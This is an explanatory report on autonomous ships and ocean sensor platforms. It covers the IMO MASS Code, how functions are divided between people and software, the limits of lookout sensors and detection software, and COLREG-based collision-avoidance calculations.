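# Which functions can be automated at sea: decisions on autonomous ships and ocean sensor platforms

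## What has to be decided at sea, and how control is divided between people and software

An autonomous ship can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for shipping safety, calls these vessels maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. The IMO adopted the first international safety code for them, the MASS Code, in May 2026. Automation at sea is much older. Autopilots have held ships on course for about a century, and on many cargo ships the engine room runs unattended overnight. Newer software does work that used to need a trained officer. It identifies other vessels, works out whether one is on a collision course and, on some ships, chooses and carries out a turn to avoid it. Oceanographers have also put thousands of uncrewed instruments into the sea, with onboard software that controls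 when they dive, surface and measure.

Operating a vessel requires many functions, each a task or group of tasks such as keeping a lookout or looking after the engine. Software may be ready for one function and far from ready for another, so asking whether a ship can sail itself is too coarse a question.

### The vessels

In the most familiar case, software on a crewed cargo ship tracks the traffic or follows the route while officers stay on the bridge. A remotely operated ship may or may not have seafarers aboard, and people can operate some or all of its functions from a remote operations centre (ROC) away from the vessel. The case for removing the whole crew is largely economic. An uncrewed ship needs no living quarters, no life support and much less safety equipment, which saves money and leaves more room for cargo, as Rødseth (2018) argued in *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic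 Factors*.

So far, such ships have mostly operated near their home coasts. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) gives the Norwegian projects Yara Birkeland and ASKO as examples of vessels restricted to a defined area of fairly sheltered national waters. In May 2026, IMO (2026) still described the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, though a growing number were in successful trials.

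An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard, steered by people on shore, by software, or by both. USVs range from the size of a surfboard to full-size ships. Many carry instruments instead of cargo and are therefore sensor platforms, which are uncrewed vehicles used mainly to measure or watch the sea. Other sensor platforms work below the surface. A float has no propulsion. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and drifts with the current in between. A glider also changes its buoyancy, but has wings that turn some of the vertical movement into forward movement. An autonomous underwater vehicle has a propeller and can follow a set track. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged platform follows the instructions it received when it last surfaced.

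### An ordinary day's decisions

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch is in charge of the bridge, usually for four hours at a time. The officer decides whether a faint light or radar echo is a vessel, whether it will come too close, whether to turn or slow down, and whether the ship is still on its planned track with enough water under it. The officer may also need to answer a radio call, or to slow down and post an extra lookout in fog. The officer must also judge when a situation is difficult enough to wake the master, who has overall responsibility for the ship.

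An engineer decides how many generators to run for the next few hours, whether an alarm means a failing pump or only a failing sensor, and whether a warm bearing can wait until the ship reaches port. Sometimes the engineer has to slow or stop the main engine, and the officers on the bridge will want to know beforehand.

The team ashore that looks after a glider or a USV makes decisions at a slower pace. It picks the next waypoint, sets how deep the vehicle dives and how often its sensors sample, and rations battery power, because each measurement and satellite call shortens the mission. It has to judge whether an unusual reading is real or caused by a dirty sensor. It also decides when to move the vehicle away from a shipping lane and when to send a boat to fetch it.

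The time available to make a decision varies. A watch officer often has minutes, an engineer facing a serious alarm may have seconds, and a mission team may have hours, until the vehicle next surfaces. People on shore can make the slow decisions over a patchy satellite link, but a person or an automated system on board has to be able to respond when a decision is urgent.

### The four steps inside a decision

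People and software can share the parts of each of these decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. It sorts functions into four categories: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can automate the acquiring of information completely and leave the selection of a decision or action entirely to a person.

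The MASS Code contains the same four steps. Its adopted text, in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Because of the "or", any one of these steps is a control action. The Code defines an agent as a human or software responsible for performing or supervising control actions. A program that only gathers and interprets radar data is therefore an agent. One piece of software may also supervise another.

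A cargo ship is heading north at 15 knots at night. A second ship, 7.4 nautical miles away and about 43 degrees off the starboard bow, is heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, they will pass about 0.3 nautical miles apart in 21 minutes, which is too close. The company has given the first two steps to software and left the other two to the officer.

| Step | What happens | Agent |
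|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Radar, cameras and a receiver for ships' identification signals pick up the other vessel | Software |
| Analyse information | The system combines the signals into one target, predicts the passing distance and time, and raises an alert | Software |
| Decide | The officer recognises a crossing situation in which the other ship has right of way, and chooses a turn to starboard to pass behind it | Officer |
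| Act | The officer sets the new course and checks that the ship is turning and the distance is opening | Officer |

Even the last row involves some software, since an autopilot moves the rudder, but the officer sets the course and watches the result.

Moving the third step to software changes the officer's role. If the software proposes the turn and waits for approval, the officer is "in the loop". If the software turns the ship by itself while the officer watches and can step in, the officer is "on the loop".

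The weak point of the arrangement in the table is that the officer's decision depends on the system's picture of the surroundings, which may be wrong or incomplete. If the system has missed a small wooden fishing boat to starboard, the officer could make the correct turn for the ship but head straight towards the boat. An officer who also looks out of the window shares the first step with the software and may catch the error. Rødseth warned that automating the early steps can mentally distance the operator from what is physically happening, which becomes a problem when the situation changes fast.

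The four steps may also tell a designer little about how people will act. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The steps are a good way to record who is responsible for what, but only trials with real operators can show how well a tired officer will respond to an alert at four in the morning.

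### Grading the whole ship, or allocating each function

Much writing about autonomous ships gives the whole vessel a grade. The best-known scale comes from the review in which IMO went through its existing rules to see how they would apply to such ships. The law firm Haynes Boone sets out its four degrees in *New international instrument to address autonomous vessels*:

1. a crewed ship with automated processes and decision support;
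2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
4. a fully autonomous ship.

Classification societies, which survey ships and write technical rules for them, have their own scales. Lloyd's Register has seven levels, AL0 to AL6. DNV has five, which cover only navigation functions. According to Rødseth and Wennersberg, both scales describe the relationship between operator and automation, from decision support, through a human on the loop, to automatic control without operator intervention.

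Such scales were useful for their designers' purposes. IMO wanted to know which rules assume a crew on board, so it mattered whether anyone was there. A classification society wants to set stricter technical requirements for more demanding automation. The grades work less well as descriptions of a ship. IMO's degrees combine how much the software does with where the people are. A crewed ship whose computer only suggests a route and a crewed ship whose software navigates alone through the night both fit most naturally under degree one, though their risks are very different.

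Rødseth and Wennersberg went further and argued that autonomy has no levels. They consider a process autonomous only when people can trust automation to control it under stated conditions without supervision. Their example is an ordinary autopilot that does exactly the same thing in three situations. When there are no obstacles ahead for long enough, it is autonomous with respect to safe sailing. In waters with obstacles, it is only automatic, because an operator has to keep judging whether it is still safe to leave it on. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator well before danger arises, it is autonomous again until the alert sounds.

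This is a persuasive argument against rating a machine with a number. Systems still differ in degree, however, because the stated conditions can be narrow or wide. A system that someone can trust only in daylight and flat calm is less capable than one that also copes with rain. Rødseth and Wennersberg accept these differences but object to measuring them on a single numeric scale.

The practical reason to avoid grading a whole ship is that one ship can be at several levels at once. In their example, fire protection may need to be autonomous for the whole voyage, while navigation is autonomous only where the anti-collision system can be trusted to call for help in time. Ordinary ships already combine levels. Rødseth pointed to the periodically unmanned engine room, where nobody is at the controls and the engineers are on call, while a full watch on the bridge monitors the machinery. The levels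 can also change during a voyage. A ship may navigate by software in open water, come under remote control near the coast and have people steer it into port. When IMO introduced the four degrees in 2018, it called them non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at more than one of them in a single voyage.

### How the MASS Code describes a ship

The definitions in the adopted MASS Code do not include degrees of autonomy, apart from the phrase "to a varying degree" in the definition of a MASS, and the form that accompanies a ship's certificate has no box for a degree. Press accounts have nonetheless applied the old scale to the new Code. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, wrote that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy" and described each one. The kinds of ship that Morgan lists can come under the Code, but the four degrees probably come from IMO's earlier planning. At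 the end of its review of the rules, IMO foresaw a Code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy".

In their place the Code uses functions and modes of operation. A mode of operation is the condition under which people or software operate the ship's functions: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. For each mode, the ship's documents have to identify

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
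- which agents, human or software, have those functions;
- how the functions are supervised, and by which agents;
- where the agents are, on board or remote;
- which other systems and people take part in the control action.

The certificate's record sets this out as a grid. For each phase of the voyage, it lists every function, the modes in which that function can run, who or what performs it, who or what supervises it, and where each of them is located. Navigation has four parts (voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route). IMO allows any or all of them to be autonomous or remotely operated, and each can run in a different mode. The ship in the table above would be recorded as having software for situational awareness and an officer for collision avoidance, whereas on IMO's old scale it would have been recorded only as degree one.

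An allocation holds only within limits, and the Code has two terms for these. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a single system or function can operate as intended. These include external conditions, such as wind, waves and location, and internal ones, such as a failed component. The operational envelope describes what the ship as a whole can and cannot safely do, including how tasks are split between people and systems. It covers the ODDs of all relevant systems.

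Fog can take a camera-based lookout system outside its ODD without taking the ship outside its envelope. Under the Code, the system should be able to detect that it has left its ODD. If the ship can slow down and someone can take over the lookout, the ship is still inside its envelope, in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the ship cannot stay inside the envelope, it has to enter a fallback state, a predefined condition such as holding position.

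A drawback of allocating control by function is that functions interact. An autonomous cargo or ballast system, for example, might change how the ship turns, so that the navigation system's assumptions about turning no longer hold. Under the Code, anyone who assesses the risk of one function should therefore consider the consequences for the others, and the navigation system should coordinate with other systems so that they do not issue conflicting commands. A grid of separate functions can hide these interactions, so the ship still needs an assessment as a whole. It also needs a human master in every mode, on board or ashore.

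### Which vessels the Code covers, and when it becomes binding

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments do not have to apply it. It covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and the ROCs that operate them. It applies to those ships only when the flag state's authority considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship counts as a MASS only if its automation augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform.

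The Code excludes passenger ships for now. It also excludes cargo high-speed craft, warships, naval auxiliaries, and other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. In the resolution adopting the Code, IMO invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to MASS below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. The 2032 date is doubtful, as several delegations called it unrealistic in May and suggested 2036, according to the main body of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, with room to revisit that target.

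An experience-building phase will come before then, in which governments and companies are to report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee agreed in May to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework and left it to the next session. The invitation to that session, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, then, the committee has not decided what operators should report or where the data will go. There may be little to report at first, since Japan's contribution to the May session described trials with four vessels and two ROCs.

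The Code itself does not cover most sensor platforms. Floats and gliders are not cargo ships. The exclusion for warships and auxiliaries covers a navy's USVs, and the exclusion for non-commercial service usually covers a government research agency's USVs. Private companies' survey boats come closest to being covered, but most are far smaller than 500 gross tonnage, so at most the invitation to governments applies to them.

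The Code's vocabulary still fits these platforms. On a typical glider mission, the vehicle's software handles the first and last of the four steps, acquiring the measurements and controlling each dive, while scientists ashore handle the middle two, analysing the data and choosing the next waypoint.

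## Keeping a lookout: detecting and identifying what is nearby

A lookout carries out the first two of the four steps, acquiring and analysing information, and must do both in time to avoid a collision. Rule 5 of COLREG, the 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea, requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by every other means that suits the conditions, so that it can fully assess the situation and the risk of collision.

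### Whether a camera counts as sight

On a strict reading of Rule 5, sight means human eyesight. According to Marine Link, when the US Congress enacted the rules for inland waters, it explained that electronic observation, such as radar, was no substitute for visual observation. US courts have taken a similar view. MySailing's *COLREGS* offers a wider reading, in which using a camera can count as sight and using a microphone as hearing. A ship with nobody on its bridge could then comply if its equipment were good enough.

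The choice of reading affects not only Rule 5 but also the rules on overtaking, crossing and meeting head-on, which apply only to vessels "in sight" of one another. Under COLREG, two vessels are in sight only when an observer on one can visually observe the other. If only a human eye counts, two uncrewed ships could approach each other in bright sunshine and those rules would not apply. That odd result counts against the strict reading, at least for cameras, which collect the same light as the eye. Radar is harder to describe as sight on either reading. It belongs with the other available means, so a ship that relied on radar alone would probably not comply with Rule 5.

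IMO seems to have assumed the wider reading of Rule 5. Its MASS Code requires ships to comply with COLREG, but also lets software maintain situational awareness and remote operators keep a watch from a remote operations centre. These provisions are consistent only if an electronic lookout can satisfy Rule 5. However, the Code is voluntary, and a court hearing a collision case could still read the rule strictly.

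Sight and hearing remain just as important under the wider reading of the rule. Norris (2018), in *Eyes and ears*, defended the rule's emphasis on them even for fully autonomous navigation, with sensors replacing human eyes and ears.

### What each sensor misses

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) surveys the sensors that ships can carry. The table draws mainly on its comparison and adds microphones.

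| Sensor | What it supplies | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and bearing of objects that reflect radio waves, at long range, day or night | Small or weakly reflecting objects; targets hidden among echoes from waves and rain |
| AIS receiver | Identity, position, course and speed, as other ships broadcast them | Vessels with no transmitter or with it switched off; false reports |
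| Visible-light camera | Shape, colour, lights and markings | Objects in darkness, glare, haze, rain or snow; exact distance |
| Thermal infrared camera | Heat outlines, day or night | Colours of navigation lights; objects against a warm background; targets in heavy rain |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Distance and shape to within centimetres | Most objects more than a few hundred metres away; targets in rain, snow or haze |
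| Microphone | Fog signals, whistles, shouts | Silent objects; exact distance |

Ships use two kinds of marine radar. X-band radar is better at detecting small targets and resolves bearings to between 0.5 and 1 degree. S-band radar has a longer wavelength and works better in rain, but it resolves bearings only to between 1 and 2.3 degrees. At three nautical miles, one degree spans about 100 metres, so two boats side by side can appear as a single echo.

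Fibreglass reflects radio waves poorly, so a small fibreglass boat may give no usable radar echo. *Electronic Outlook* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Danish Maritime Authority, also lists sea kayaks and containers lost overboard among the objects that radar can miss. The automatic identification system (AIS) misses many small boats too, because they have no transmitter.

Sound signals carry only a short distance. COLREG requires the whistle of a vessel under 20 metres long to be audible at only half a nautical mile, and that of the largest ships at two. A ship and a small boat closing at a combined 36 knots cover half a nautical mile in 50 seconds.

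### From separate signals to a list of vessels

The software has to turn these signals into one list of vessels, with each vessel's position, course, speed and, if possible, identity. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with radar, AIS and a camera.

In the first stage, detection, the radar picks up echoes, the AIS receiver decodes messages, and a neural network draws boxes around the vessels in one camera image per second. A network trained on everyday photographs scored 58% on a standard detection measure that penalises both misses and false detections. After training on ship images it scored 91%, and a version that took in larger images scored 94%.

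Next comes association, in which the software decides which echo, AIS report and camera box belong to the same vessel. For each possible pair of an echo and an AIS report, NavEYE calculates a mismatch from the differences (Δ) in position, speed and course, each divided by its expected error:

D = √[(Δlatitude / 0.005°)² + (Δlongitude / 0.005°)² + (Δspeed / 3 knots)² + (Δcourse / 3°)²]

The software rejects pairs with D above 3. Suppose an echo and a report lie 300 metres apart on a north–south line, which is 0.0027 degrees of latitude, and differ by 3 knots in speed and 6 degrees in course. D is then √(0.29 + 0 + 1 + 4), or 2.3, so they could be the same ship. From the remaining pairs, the software picks the one-to-one matching with the smallest total mismatch. The expected error of 0.005 degrees of latitude is more than 500 metres, and several ships in a harbour can be that close together,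 so the software needs speed and course to tell them apart.

To match the camera's boxes, the software works out a vessel's bearing from its horizontal position in the image. The vessel's vertical position gives a rough distance, since more distant vessels appear closer to the horizon.

The third stage, tracking, combines the matched measurements over time. AIS position errors stay fairly constant while radar errors grow with distance, so NavEYE gives radar less weight for distant ships. It also smooths the change when one source drops out. In a simulated loss of AIS, switching straight to radar moved a ship's apparent position by 210 metres at once, and NavEYE's blending cut the jump to 23 metres. The software uses the track to predict the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time until the vessels reach it (TCPA), so a false jump can distort both predictions by looking like a turn.

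Classification, the last stage, identifies the type of vessel or object. The type affects which vessel must give way, which is decided during collision avoidance.

Liu and colleagues tested NavEYE on 135 minutes of recordings from a route near Zhoushan, China. It matched 96.5% of the vessels in the camera images to the right radar and AIS track in open water, 80.4% in ports and anchorages, and 74.9% in narrow channels. In the channels, where there is least room for error, it therefore mismatched or failed to match about a quarter of the vessels. A mismatch can be worse than a missing match, since it shows the operator one ship with another's name and course. The team chose separate settings for each type of water, which may make the results look better than they would be in service, where the ship would have to recognise which settings to use.

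### How far away the lookout has to detect a vessel

The required detection range is the closing speed multiplied by the time needed to decide and manoeuvre. A ship at 16 knots and a boat heading straight towards it at 20 knots close at 36 knots. If the ship needs six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, to confirm the track, choose a manoeuvre and complete it, the lookout must detect the boat at 3.6 nautical miles. Slowing the ship to 8 knots reduces the required range to 2.8 miles. If an operator ashore needs two more minutes, the range at the original speed rises to 4.8 miles.

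A wide-angle camera cannot give early warning of a small boat. NavEYE's camera spreads 1,920 pixels over about 63 degrees. At 3.6 nautical miles, a ten-metre boat covers two or three pixels from the side. From ahead, it may be only three metres wide and cover less than one pixel. In that view it reaches ten pixels across at about 470 metres, which leaves 25 seconds before the vessels meet at a closing speed of 36 knots. Early warning therefore has to come from radar, from AIS if the boat has it, or from a zoom lens that covers only a narrow slice of the horizon at a time.

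### Why a high detection rate per image can mislead

Developers often report the share of objects a system finds in single images. A rate of 90% can seem more than enough, because the same boat appears in hundreds of successive images. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the boat in ten images in a row would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

When a system misses an object in one image, the cause usually persists in the next. Suppose it finds nine boats out of ten in every image but never finds the tenth, a white hull in the sun's glare. Its detection rate is 90% per image, but it will miss that boat however long it watches. Real systems fall between this case and one in which misses are independent from image to image. In the Danish study, most missed objects were distant and covered few pixels, and such objects stay small in the images until they come closer.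 The system will probably detect them eventually, but perhaps too late for the ship to avoid them.

Adding sensors helps less than one would expect from the numbers, because several sensors can miss the same vessel. A kayak at dusk has no AIS, hardly shows on radar and looks tiny to a camera, so all three can miss it. Heavy rain weakens radar, thermal cameras and ordinary cameras at once. A more useful measure would be the share of vessels that the system has found and is tracking correctly by the required range, with separate figures for small craft and bad weather. None of the trials below report this measure.

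### Navigators against cameras

Blanke's team compared human and electronic lookouts. In the summer of 2018, they put eye-tracking glasses on ferry navigators in Danish waters and filmed the same views. They noted when a navigator's gaze first rested on an object, then ran software on the recordings to see when it first detected and classified the same object. On average, the software was 24 seconds earlier overall, 30 seconds earlier for ships and 11 for buoys.

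The differences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If they follow the bell curve that the team fitted to them, the navigator was first about 28% of the time. The average includes only objects that both sides detected. A navigator's first fixation on an object does not show when they became aware of it, because they may already have seen it on the radar screen, and the glasses could not show which radar target they were looking at. The glasses also did not work in the dark, so the comparison covers only daylight.

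In a separate check on still images, the software found all 130 nearby ships and buoys. Among distant objects, it found about 66% of the ships and 33% of the buoys. It also reported 34 ships and 6 buoys that did not exist, often by mistaking clouds or distant land for ships. Because the software does not tire, it could help a navigator who also has to deal with passengers, machinery and paperwork. The study does not show that it could replace the navigator. Blanke and colleagues proposed it mainly as decision support, perhaps with the bridge left unattended temporarily when there was little or no traffic.

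### Night, fog and small objects in 2026

Thermal cameras help a great deal at night. An hour after sunset, the Danish team's colour camera could barely separate a freighter's few lights from those on shore, while the thermal image showed the ship clearly. But observers use the red, green and white of navigation lights to judge which way a vessel is heading, and thermal cameras do not record these colours, so a ship that sails at night needs both kinds of camera.

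In *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026) describe five contests they ran for detection software. In one, the software received visible, thermal and lidar data together and was scored on the overlap between the areas it marked as moving obstacles and the areas those obstacles actually covered. Even with the thermal and lidar data, the winner's score fell from 78.8% by day to 35.4% at night, and the runner-up's fell from 70.3% to 7.4%.

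In another contest, which used only thermal images, the best entry scored 0.83 out of 1 when a detection had to overlap the real object by only half. It took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor, long enough for a boat approaching at 36 knots to travel 1.2 to 1.8 nautical miles. The organisers' basic detector processed about 32 images a second but scored 0.63. Small objects were the main difficulty, and half the buoys and other navigational objects were less than about 8 pixels wide.

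A third contest required software to process at least 30 images a second on a small onboard device. The best entry found about 70% of moving obstacles, but 37% of the obstacles it reported were false. With that many false alarms, an officer may start to ignore the alerts. These contests use difficult images and score each one separately, so a complete ship system with radar and tracking should do better. Even so, the results don't support relying on cameras alone for the lookout at night.

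The evidence on fog is more limited. In a MaCVi contest on labelling whole scenes, the winning entry beat a specialised maritime model in rain and fog, but the specialised model did better overall. Kiefer and colleagues attributed such robustness to training on very large image collections. NavEYE's test data contain no fog or rain, and the survey by Liu and colleagues still lists benchmarks for restricted visibility as an open challenge.

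Some researchers use software to try to remove haze from images. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) proposes judging such software by the visibility distance it restores. It suggests that a rise in visibility from below 1,000 metres to above 2,000 could let authorities return to normal navigation.

Haze limits how much software can improve a camera image. In the standard model, an object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% remains. If visibility is 1,000 metres, a boat one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away keeps 0.05 to the power 1.852, or about 0.4%, of its contrast, which is roughly one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Software cannot restore detail that the camera did not record, and it does not help the crews of other vessels see through the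 fog.

An estimate of visibility is better used to warn that fog is about to take a camera-based lookout system outside its operational design domain (ODD). When visibility drops below the required range, radar and AIS may still detect large ships, but they may miss small boats, so the ship has to slow down.

### Turning a watchkeeper's duties into requirements

An authority that approves an uncrewed vessel needs to know what the vessel's lookout must do and how well. Kjeldstad, Kufoalor and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the existing watchkeeping regulations as a baseline for developing functional requirements*, tested whether Norway's watchkeeping regulation for crews could define these requirements. They listed lookout and navigation tasks from a DNV guideline, a British code of practice and research on autonomous ships, and found that the regulation covered all of them.

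This result is helpful, but Kjeldstad and colleagues acknowledged that DNV may have drawn on the same international conventions, which would explain some of the agreement. The larger problem was that the regulation often doesn't specify how well someone must perform a task. It can rely on a qualified person with good senses, but a camera has no equivalent certificate. Similarly, the MASS Code calls for "adequate situational awareness" but gives no detection range or rate. At the other extreme, one item on the team's list requires a vessel to recognise all known unsafe operating conditions "with no false negatives", which no perception system described here comes near achieving.

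Kjeldstad and colleagues suggested requiring cameras to detect ships' lights at the minimum distances of visibility set by COLREG's Rule 22. Designers can test a camera against these distances, but they are too short for the boat in the example above. Rule 22 requires the masthead light of a vessel under 12 metres long to be visible at only two nautical miles, and its red and green sidelights at one. At a closing speed of 36 knots, two miles leave 3 minutes and 20 seconds of the six minutes needed. A human lookout faces the same limit. Rule 22 could serve as a minimum for the camera, while the ship's speed and manoeuvring time determine the range required of the lookout as a whole.

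### What a human lookout still adds

People are better than automatic detectors at handling unexpected objects. A detector learns the categories its designers have labelled. The Danish software could recognise only ships and buoys, and the MaCVi scene-labelling contest used eight kinds of moving obstacle, one of which was "other". A person who sees a half-sunken container or a line of drifting net floats can decide to stay clear without first classifying it. Models that combine images with language may narrow this gap, but the survey by Liu and colleagues still lists that kind of scene understanding among the open challenges.

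A good lookout also anticipates. On the ferry Pernille, which crosses a busy shipping lane off Elsinore, the Kronborg headland can hide approaching ships from both the navigator and the radar. Blanke's team saw the navigator keep glancing at the headland with no vessel in view, knowing from experience that a large, fast ship might appear from behind it. Experience also often lets people guess what a vessel will do, for instance that a sailing boat nearing the shore will soon have to turn. Seafarers also speak of "ship sense", the feel of a vessel's balance and vibration, and some told researchers that they feared losing it in an ROC.

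Human lookouts also fail. Roche, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, recalled the collision between the container ship Ever Smart and the tanker Alexandra 1. The court largely blamed the Ever Smart, which was on the wrong side of the channel, going too fast and without a good visual lookout. Its master saw the tanker only once the tanker's deck lights were on, and Roche argued that thermal cameras might have detected it sooner. On a ship with people on the bridge, it therefore makes sense to run the software continuously alongside a human lookout.

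If the bridge is empty, someone ashore has to be able to see and hear through the ship's cameras and microphones clearly enough to recognise a call for help. COLREG's distress signals include red flares, orange smoke, and a person slowly raising and lowering outstretched arms. Software that only detects that person's boat and labels it correctly would miss the arm signal.

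## Avoiding collisions

Collision-avoidance software uses the lookout's list of nearby vessels, the planned route and often a chart to work out what course and speed the ship should hold for the next few minutes. It either proposes the manoeuvre to an officer or sends it straight to the autopilot. Mariners call the ship making the decision "own ship" and the other vessel the "target".

### The steering rules

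When two vessels risk colliding, COLREG usually gives them complementary roles. The give-way vessel has to keep clear. The stand-on vessel has to hold its course and speed, so that the other can predict where it will be. These are the rules that matter most to the software:

| Rule | Situation | What COLREG requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | Take the precautions that good seamanship calls for; depart from the rules if that is necessary to avoid immediate danger |
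| 8 | Any avoiding action | Act positively and in ample time, and pass at a safe distance |
| 13 | Overtaking (approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam) | The overtaking vessel keeps clear, on either side |
| 14 | Two power-driven vessels meeting head-on | Both turn to starboard |
| 15 | Two power-driven vessels crossing | The vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead |
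| 16 | Give-way vessel | Take early and substantial action |
| 17 | Stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed; it may act once the other is clearly failing to, and must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone |
| 18 | Vessels of different types | A power-driven vessel gives way to vessels that are fishing, sailing, out of command or restricted in their ability to manoeuvre |
| 19 | Vessels out of sight of each other in or near fog | Neither stands on; each avoids turning to port for a vessel ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel |

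Because Rules 13 to 18 apply only between vessels in sight of one another, a ship that should hold its course in clear weather may have to turn in fog. The software therefore needs data on visibility as well as the other ship's position.

COLREG gives no figures for several of these terms, such as how many minutes are "ample time" or how many miles are a "safe distance". *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), which describes a simulator for training navigation software, quotes the part of Rule 8 that calls for alterations "large enough to be readily apparent" to the other vessel, by eye or on radar. Good seamanship is even vaguer, meaning roughly what an experienced mariner would do with a given ship, weather and depth of water. A laden tanker needs far more time to turn than an eight-metre workboat, so no single figure would suit both.

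### Predicting the closest approach

The software first works out whether there is a risk of collision. Let r be the target's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity relative to own ship. If both vessels hold course and speed, the distance d between them after time t satisfies

d² = |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|²

The distance is smallest where the derivative of d² is zero, which is where 2(r·v) + 2t|v|² = 0. That gives the time to the closest point of approach, and putting this time back into the relative position gives the distance there:

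TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means that the vessels are already moving apart.

Suppose own ship heads north at 12 knots, and a target 3 nautical miles east and 4 north of it heads west at 9 knots. With east first and north second, r = (3, 4) and v = (−9, 0) − (0, 12) = (−9, −12). Then r·v = −75 and |v|² = 225, so TCPA is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. CPA is |(3, 4) + (−3, −4)| = 0, so the ships will collide.

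The target is to starboard, so own ship must give way. The table compares some of its options, as if a ship could turn or slow down instantly.

| Own ship's action | CPA (nautical miles) | Time from the action to CPA | Where own ship passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 | 20 min | Collision |
| Turn 30° to starboard now | 1.58 | 16 min | Behind the target |
| Turn 30° to starboard in ten minutes | 0.79 | 8 min | Behind the target |
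| Slow to 6 knots now | 1.66 | 26 min | Behind the target |
| Turn 30° to port now | 1.77 | 26 min | Ahead of the target |

Software that only maximised CPA would choose the turn to port because it gives the widest gap. But that turn takes own ship across the target's bow, which a give-way vessel should avoid under Rule 15.

Waiting ten minutes halves the CPA because the ships are then half as far apart and everything else is the same. Own ship would then have to turn about 66 degrees to restore a CPA of 1.58 miles. The same arithmetic can quantify "ample time". If the company requires a CPA of one mile, own ship has to start a 30-degree turn within about seven minutes. This response deadline is shorter for a real ship, which takes time to turn.

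### Rule-based logic

In the simplest systems, the designer specifies a fixed manoeuvre for each kind of encounter, and the software selects one using the tracks and CPA figures. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes software that scores every target on its CPA figures and closing speed and picks the one with the highest risk. If own ship has to avoid that target, the software commands half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard, to leave the target on the port side.

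An inspector can read such logic line by line and see why the ship turned. In the crossing above, the ship would turn the right way. But the logic can respond to only one target in each decision interval, so if a fishing boat lay to starboard, the fixed turn could take the ship straight towards it.

Designers can also use written logic to classify the encounter and another method to choose the manoeuvre. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (2019) describes software that labels each target from the geometry and the CPA figures, then chooses the track through layers of optimisation. The software avoided collision in all three simulated scenarios, which included several vessels at once and vessels that ignored COLREG.

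### Velocity obstacles

A velocity obstacle is the set of own-ship velocities that would lead to a collision if the target held its course and speed. To find it, the software draws a safety circle around the target and identifies every velocity that would carry own ship into the circle. It then chooses the remaining velocity closest to the planned one. In the worked crossing, with a circle of one mile and own ship still at 12 knots, the obstacle rules out all courses from about 17 degrees to port to 19 degrees to starboard. Based on geometry alone, the software would again choose port, the slightly smaller turn, so the designer has to add COLREG as a separate constraint.

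Shallow water is a further constraint. Lützhöft and Porathe (2024), in a chapter of *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping*, point out that a manoeuvre to avoid another ship can conflict with the officer's other main task, keeping the ship from running aground. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, put both tasks into one calculation:

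1. The software selects the targets whose CPA and TCPA are both below set thresholds.
2. It builds a velocity obstacle for each, enlarged to allow for errors in the target's measured position and speed.
3. It keeps only the velocities that pass each target on the side COLREG requires.
4. It covers each shoal with circles and treats them as stationary obstacles.
5. It picks the allowed velocity closest to the planned one, and limits how fast the ship changes to it. If no velocity is allowed, it commands a stop.

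The team simulated a ship travelling at about 19 knots in two encounters near shoals. It passed a single head-on ship at 552 metres. When a second ship also crossed from starboard, the smallest separation was 597 metres. Avoiding the ships and shoals made the route about 12% longer than a straight line. Calculations took less than a millisecond on average and never more than six milliseconds. Two runs are enough to show that the method is fast, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail.

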